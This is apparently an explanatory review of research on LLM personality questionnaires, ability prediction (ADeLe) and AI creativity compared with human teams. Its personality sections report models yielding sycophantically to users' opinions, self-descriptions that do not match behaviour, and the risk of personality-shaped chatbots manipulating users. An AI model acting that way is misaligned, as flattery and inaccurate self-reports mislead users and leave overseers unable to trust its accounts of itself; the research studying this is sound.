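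Four of the larger models then wrote social media posts from the same 2,250 descriptions, and an automated tool called Apply Magic Sauce estimated personality from the text. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. Flan-PaLM 540B's posts were full of words like "happy" and "relaxing" when it played someone extremely low in neuroticism, and words like "hate" and "depressed" when it played someone extremely high. Some posts also contained stereotypes, such as a character very low in openness expressing conservative political views.

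The comparison with people favors the models. Most people are near the middle of each trait, but the prompts spread the characters evenly from one extreme to the other, and a wider spread usually produces a higher correlation. The same adjectives also shaped the questionnaire answers and the posts. A model told to be extremely anxious will probably choose anxious answers and write anxious posts, even if neither reflects how it behaves without the instruction.

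### Role-play or disposition?

The validity results have the same weakness. Nearly all the variation came from characters the researchers had assigned, and some biographies nearly gave away the answers. One speaker is "usually very shy", another has depression and anxiety, and a third says people notice how organised they are. A model that plays the shy speaker well will score low on both extraversion scales. The two scores would match because both describe the character, even if the model had no level of extraversion of its own.

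Serapio-García and colleagues call the models' traits "synthetic" throughout and limit their main finding to some models "under specific prompting configurations". They do not claim that models have personalities in the human sense. In the business school's announcement, Serapio-García called it "a loaded question" whether these models have a personality. The paper's stronger statements are harder to defend, such as the claim that questionnaire scores capture "latent" personality levels that show up in later behaviour.

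A critique from the same year also used personas but got a less favourable result. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the 60-item BFI-2, with 100 completed questionnaires for each way of prompting. None of the three models reproduced the pattern found in people, where the items sort into five clear groups, one per trait. Without personas or some other source of variation, the answers varied too little to run the analysis.

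Sühr and colleagues also found that models tended to agree with opposite statements, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". They measured this as the difference between a model's average trait scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, on positively worded and reversed items. The difference averaged close to zero across about a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's result was higher than that of 89% of people but within the normal human range.

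Serapio-García and colleagues ran a similar analysis of item groups, but only as an exploration. More than 72% of the items fell into the expected group in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with fewer than 45% in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. They gave these results little weight, partly because 50 reused biographies do not vary randomly as individuals do. This is a good reason for caution about the factor analysis, but it also applies to the other correlations, which treat the 1,250 respondents as a population.

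### Do the answers predict behaviour?

A questionnaire could still be useful if its scores predicted what a model does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 instruction-tuned models and tasks adapted from psychology. One task measured risk-taking by having the model decide how many cards to turn over in a game with gains and losses. Another measured sycophancy, the tendency to give in to what a user thinks, by having the model answer a moral dilemma and then showing it the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

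Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of all links went in that direction.

Han and colleagues also gave the models an agreeable persona and tested which measures could detect it. Self-reported agreeableness detected it clearly, with a regression coefficient of 3.95. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, and no more than 0.32 with other wordings of the persona. This seems to conflict with the social media experiment, where personas changed the output a great deal. The likely explanation is that writing a post in character is similar to answering a questionnaire in character, while a card game or a moral dilemma requires a decision.

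The Big Five may also be the wrong instrument. Even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific act. Much of the same team therefore tried narrower questions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards the task itself, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this game.

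When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on three tasks, similar to the figure for people. The highest correlation for the Big Five was 0.07. On a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, stronger stated intentions to avoid bias were associated with more stereotyped responses.

In practice, a tester would question a model in one conversation and users would talk to it in another. Kocielnik and colleagues found that separating the two lowered the correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty and from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models' answers about sycophancy stayed fairly stable between conversations, but their behaviour did not. Answering the questions had apparently influenced what the models did next. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama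 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall link across conversations. Giving the models personas made their self-descriptions more consistent but did not restore the link in any of the other nine.

The questionnaires may also work poorly on language models because psychologists wrote them for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The 25 models answered each item 30 times without a persona, so the differences came from the models themselves. The answers fell into five factors, all with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. The models also wrote 2,500 responses to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses.

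Contreras's test was highly reliable but had almost no validity as a measure of behaviour. The average correlation between the self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09. The human ratings contained a usable signal, because their average correlation with ratings by other language models was 0.51. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, although with only 25 models even that figure is uncertain. For guardedness, or caution about requests, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself far less guarded than the average model, but people judged it slightly more guarded than average.

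These newer results matter because the 18 models in the original study are now old, the most recent being a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Larger and better-trained models did better on the study's own checks, so later ones might pass them easily. But Contreras and Kocielnik and colleagues used more recent models and still found little connection between test scores and behaviour. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) compared 56 models with large human samples on questionnaires and behavioural tasks. They reached an even more negative conclusion, attributing the profiles to the instruments rather than the models.

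However, some evidence supports the idea that models have consistent styles of answering. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that nine models had distinct profiles on seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, although the profiles depended on context.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, found features inside a single model with 8 billion parameters that responded to descriptions of a trait. The one for conscientiousness was active for 347 of 500 highly conscientious reactions and only 31 of 500 careless ones, and rewording the descriptions hardly changed this. Turning such features up or down changed the model's advice in everyday situations and its results on social tasks. A model can therefore contain something like a trait that affects what it does. The experiment does not show that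 a questionnaire can measure how strong that trait is when nobody is adjusting it.

### Safety and the misuse of shaped personalities

Serapio-García and colleagues hoped that developers would use their method to audit models before release, predict toxic behaviour and steer models away from harmful traits such as very low agreeableness. The later studies give little support for using the method to make such predictions. A developer could give a chatbot a patient, careful persona, get the intended scores on a questionnaire and still not know how it would respond to a user who pressed it to agree with something false. Serapio-García similarly said in the announcement that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks.

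The study also warns about misuse. People are easier to persuade when a message matches their personality, so a chatbot that adapts its personality to each user could be better at manipulating them. Shaping a model's personality could also make machine-written misinformation harder to detect, because one way of spotting such text relies on its lack of emotion. A more humanlike chatbot could harm users' well-being and privacy. Cambridge Judge Business School also mentions the risk of so-called AI psychosis and says the authors want regulation to ensure transparency and prevent misuse.

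The evidence for these dangers is stronger than the evidence for the method as an audit. Manipulation only requires a prompt to change the text that a user reads, and the social media experiment showed that prompts can do this. Stephen Fitz and Peter Romero, who co-wrote the study, have since worked with Hernández-Orallo on whether shaping also changes what a model can do and how safe it is (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, 2025).

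Serapio-García said in Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* that rules are pointless if regulators do not know what they are measuring. On present evidence, a regulator could use a personality questionnaire to check whether a persona prompt had changed how a chatbot describes itself. To find out how the chatbot treats people, the regulator would have to test its behaviour in conversations separate from the questionnaire.

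## What have Sun's studies of AI ability and creativity found?

Sun's other AI studies measure ability through tasks whose results people can check, whereas a personality questionnaire relies on a model's description of itself. He was one of many contributors to a method for predicting which questions a model will answer correctly. He also had a leading role in two studies of creativity, which has no answer key, so people have to judge the results.

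### Ability profiles

The prediction method is called ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels". *Nature* published the paper on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Sun was ninth of 26 authors, and the corresponding authors were Lexin Zhou, Xing Xie and José Hernández-Orallo. ADeLe puts construct-oriented evaluation into practice in three steps.

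The first step is to rate questions by what they demand. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need for it. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. A puzzle that asks where Sally will look for her marble after someone moved it while she was away might need level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way. On a sample, its ratings had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 with ratings that five people had agreed on.

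The second step is to run a model on the questions and find the level at which it succeeds half the time. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, the researchers used only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one for science. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3, so it has an even chance of correctly answering a science question of level 4.3 and a better chance on easier ones. Each of the 15 models has 18 such scores, which make up its ability profile.

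The third step compares the profile with the demands of a new task. Suppose an AI model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task needs level 4 of the second ability and the model has only 2. For their actual forecasts, Zhou and colleagues used a more flexible method. They trained a separate statistical model on each AI system's past results to predict success from the 19 ratings.

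Sun's number series work estimated the difficulty of each feature from students' answers. ADeLe's levels come from written definitions instead, so a model's profile stays the same when other models are added to the comparison. This avoids having to decide what counts as a population of AI systems.

### How good are the predictions?

Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. The figure appears to be AUROC, a different statistic, which Zhou and colleagues reported as 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B. AUROC is the chance that the forecast ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, and guessing would give 0.5. The difference matters because OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success for o1 would be 84% accurate without using any information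 about the questions.

The 0.88 also applies to new questions from tasks that the forecasting tool had already seen. The preprint's results for less familiar material were lower:

| AI system | New questions, familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Average of all 15, weighted by accuracy | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

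These forecasts are still useful. Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model to predict success from the text of the question, and it did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.69 on unfamiliar benchmarks. The demand ratings therefore predict success on new material better than the wording does. The forecast probabilities were off by an average of about 1 percentage point for familiar tasks and 4 points for unfamiliar benchmarks. An error of 4 points would matter a lot to a hospital deciding which AI output to accept unchecked.

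The ratings also revealed problems with the benchmarks. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 of them claim to measure with what their questions demand, and found no overlap for nine. SciBench had the most overlap, at 40%. The criteria are strict, since a benchmark needs questions at a wide range of levels to count as measuring an ability. Some tests of reasoning about time failed because nearly all their questions were about equally demanding. Other tests required abilities that their designers had not mentioned. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logic also requires a lot of knowledge.

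This may explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding.

Zhou and colleagues found that six of the dimensions predicted success about as well as all 19, and some of the scales are closely correlated, so the predictions do not prove that the 18 scales measure 18 separate abilities. They also acknowledge that the battery has few very hard questions, covers only text and includes only about 300 questions that test understanding of other minds. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, they write that every list of abilities is "culture-laden". The ADeLe Team has called for new versions to keep up with more powerful models and agents.

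### Thirteen creative tasks

Researchers usually define a creative idea as one that is both novel and useful, and have several people rate each idea independently. In *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans* (2024), joint first authors Sun and Yuzhuo Yuan and their colleagues used this approach to compare five language models with 467 applicants to a master's programme in China. The applicants took the test as part of their admission exam, which gave them a reason to try hard.

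Most earlier comparisons had relied on a single task, often thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object. Sun and colleagues wrote 13 tasks in three areas. For divergent thinking, people listed ways to keep warm on a desert island or to pick fruit from a tall tree. The problem-solving tasks included improving a bicycle and getting people to save water, and the writing tasks included a story linking six emojis.

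The best models, Claude and GPT-4, ranked on average at the 52nd percentile of the human participants. The five models together averaged the 59th percentile in problem solving, the 55th in divergent thinking and only the 25th in writing. Humans wrote more touching and memorable slogans to advertise a robot companion for elderly people, while the models produced generic statements.

These scores are out of date, because the researchers collected the AI answers between April and June 2023. The comparison is also weaker because judges scored the human answers and a first batch from GPT-3.5 in one round, then the full set of AI answers in a later round. If scoring was stricter or more lenient in the second round, all the AI percentiles would shift. The first GPT-3.5 batch went through both rounds, so the researchers could at least check for such a difference.

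### How ten answers came to equal ten people

A user can ask a model the same question many times and keep the best answer. Sun and colleagues therefore also asked how large a group of people would match one model that had ten tries. They calculated this as follows:

1. Take ten answers from one model and add the answers of N randomly chosen people.
2. Rank them all by rating and count how many of the top ten came from the model.
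3. Repeat with 1,000 random draws of people and take the average.
4. Find the N at which the model and the people each supply half of the top ten.

Averaged over 11 of the tasks, N was 10 for GPT-4 and Claude, 9 for Qwen and SparkDesk, and 8 for GPT-3.5.

The "equivalent to ten people" result mostly restates the finding that the best models were about average. If a model's answers were exactly as good and as varied in quality as the applicants' answers, ten of the model's answers would match those of ten people by definition. The result still matters in practice, because ten answers from a model cost far less than a meeting of ten employees.

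The advantage shrank as the number of answers grew. Beyond the first ten, matching each additional person took about two more AI answers, and more than seven in creative writing. The models were good at producing decent ideas but less good at producing exceptional ones. When Sun and colleagues pooled all the answers, people supplied about two-thirds of the top ten, although the models had contributed around half of the pool on most tasks.

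### AI teams against human teams

Everyone in the 2024 study worked alone, and Sun and colleagues suggested that future research should test AI agents that talk to one another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with newer models in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*. Sun was last author and joint corresponding author with David Stillwell. He also jointly supervised the project and helped to collect the data and manage the ratings. Funding came from an early-career seed fund at the Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery, a small grant from Cambridge Judge Business School and a Microsoft research programme. Two of the authors work for Microsoft, but according to the paper, the company had no role in the design or analysis.

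In the study, 114 teams of three or six people produced 341 valid ideas. Teams of three or six AI agents, each a language model, took turns and produced 4,541 ideas under 71 combinations of settings. Both the human and AI teams worked on six problems, including plastic waste, staff turnover and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say the word "sorry".

Five trained judges rated every idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from. Hu and colleagues rescaled the ratings so that the lowest in each task became 0 and the highest became 1, then multiplied each idea's novelty by its usefulness to get a creativity score. An idea with 0.6 for novelty and 0.5 for usefulness would score 0.30.

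The AI teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151. Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups (about 0.10 here), was 1.50. Researchers often call 0.8 a large effect. If the scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI idea would score higher than a randomly chosen human idea about 86% of the time.

Nearly all of the AI teams' lead came from novelty, where they averaged 0.532 and the human teams 0.309. Usefulness was almost equal, at 0.583 for the AI teams and 0.569 for the human teams. The AI teams were ahead on all six problems, and the gap stayed about the same when Hu and colleagues accounted for the dependence between ideas from the same team or setting.

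### How much does teamwork add?

Single models averaged between 0.253 and 0.306, well above the human teams. The table compares single models with teams under five formats. GPT-4.1 is a standard model, and o3-high is OpenAI's o3 set to reason at length before it answers.

| Format | What the agents did | GPT-4.1 | o3-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Answered alone | 0.253 | 0.306 |
| No discussion | Proposed ideas, rated them and kept the top one | 0.212 | 0.322 |
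| Open | Talked freely until one agent wrote a summary | 0.224 | 0.329 |
| Instructed | Took turns to accept, revise or replace an idea | 0.277 | 0.345 |
| Progressive | Produced novel ideas first, then made them practical | 0.296 | 0.324 |
| Iterative | Proposed a new idea each turn and kept the highest-rated | 0.308 | 0.343 |

Working alone, GPT-4.1 had about two-thirds of the lead over human teams that it had in its best team format. For o3-high, the share was about four-fifths. Picking the best of several formats after seeing the results tends to exaggerate how much teamwork adds. In two formats, GPT-4.1 teams did worse than GPT-4.1 alone. The format made little difference to o3-high, perhaps because it already tries out and rejects ideas while reasoning.

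Giving the agents personas drawn from the human participants made the GPT-4.1 teams' ideas more useful but less novel, leaving their overall creativity roughly unchanged. Teams of six did no better than teams of three, whether human (0.142 against 0.155) or GPT-4.1 (0.271 against 0.280), and neither difference was statistically significant. Longer discussions did not help either, and letting the most eager agent speak next slightly lowered the scores.

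Hu and colleagues also represented each contribution to a discussion as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and traced the conversation's path through it. Both human and AI teams had better ideas when the discussion ranged widely instead of staying on one theme. Human teams did best when they moved between topics in small steps, but step size made no difference for AI teams. These path measures explained only 8.6% of the variation in the AI teams' creativity, or 32.6% when combined with the task, the model and the discussion format. The findings are correlational, so making a conversation range more widely might not improve the ideas.

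### Testing the comparison

Hu and colleagues recruited 462 people for the human teams through university mailing lists and the business school's pool of research participants. They were not professional problem-solvers. Their average age was 28, and just over half were students. They received £15 for about an hour, and each team had up to 12 minutes per problem. A company's product designers, with a week and knowledge of the business, would be a much harder comparison.

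Working as a team may also have held the people back. In the 2024 paper, Sun and colleagues cite abundant evidence that people produce more and better ideas when they work separately and pool the results than when they brainstorm together. The 2026 study did not include a group that worked separately. The AI teams beat people who talked with each other, but the gap might be smaller against the best idea from three people working alone.

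The judges rated only the written ideas. GPT-4.1 reworded every idea in plain language and in under 100 words to hide its source. This removed jargon and brand names, but GPT-4.1 was told to keep short ideas short, so an AI idea with several worked-out parts could still look more impressive than a brief human one. The judges agreed fairly well, with average reliabilities of 0.83 for novelty and 0.75 for usefulness, but they could still have been wrong about which ideas would work.

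One of the highest-scoring ideas, at 0.74, was to turn plastic waste into paving tiles that generate electricity from footsteps and help power free public Wi-Fi. Nobody had to work out how much power the tiles would produce or what they would cost. Novelty meant originality compared with the other answers, so an idea already on sale could still score well.

Multiplying the two ratings makes the AI lead look bigger than it is. The AI average is almost double the human average, but only 27% higher when the ratings are added instead (1.12 versus 0.88). Neither ratio means much, because zero is the score of the lowest-rated idea in the pool. The lead does not depend on multiplication, since d is still 1.37 with added scores.

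Multiplying the two ratings matters more for the very best ideas, because it favours ideas with balanced ratings. An idea rated 0.5 for both novelty and usefulness scores 0.25, while one rated 0.9 for novelty and 0.2 for usefulness scores only 0.18, although its ratings add up to more. Hu and colleagues listed the ten most creative ideas for each problem, and all 60 came from AI. People had contributed only 7% of the ideas, but they took 12 of the 60 top places for novelty alone and 15 of the 60 for usefulness alone.

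In Hu and colleagues' study, the more novel ideas tended to be less useful, whether they came from AI teams or humans. The reported averages and spreads imply a correlation between the two ratings of roughly −0.5 for AI ideas and −0.6 for human ones. The AI teams' ideas were more novel overall, but these correlations suggest that the teams still faced a trade-off between novelty and usefulness, which Hu and colleagues conclude they largely overcome.

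### Do AI ideas resemble one another?

Answers can score highly on average and still be repetitive. In the 2024 study, Sun and colleagues measured how similar the answers were in wording and found that the human answers were the least alike on every task. When a task asked for several ideas, the ideas within a single AI answer were usually more alike than those within a human answer. Judges also found that the two stories each person wrote differed more than the two from a model, except for Claude's on one task. Sun and colleagues present this as a replication of other recent work. One study they cite, by Cox, Abdul and Ooi, found that GPT-4 wrote a less varied set of motivational messages than people did.

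Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, made the ideas within an answer more varied but did not reliably make them more creative. Variety and quality therefore need to be measured separately.

The published examples from the 2026 creativity study suggest that newer models have the same problem. The scores can't show whether they do, because judges rated one idea at a time. Four of the top five ideas for the "sorry" pandemic replace the word with a touch or tap on the chest. Two of the top five for staff turnover give each employee 100 digital shares or tokens every three months for colleagues to invest in, and two of the top five for supply chains send out decoy shipments. These examples include only the top ideas, and there is no matching list of human ideas to compare them with.

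Both findings can be true. Suppose ten AI teams all propose a tap on the chest, while ten human teams propose ten different things, most of them worse. Judges could fairly give the AI teams the higher average. The AI would be the better choice for someone who needs one good idea, but someone who wants ten different approaches would get only one from the AI teams. Ten competing companies that put the same problem to the same model would also end up with one approach among them.
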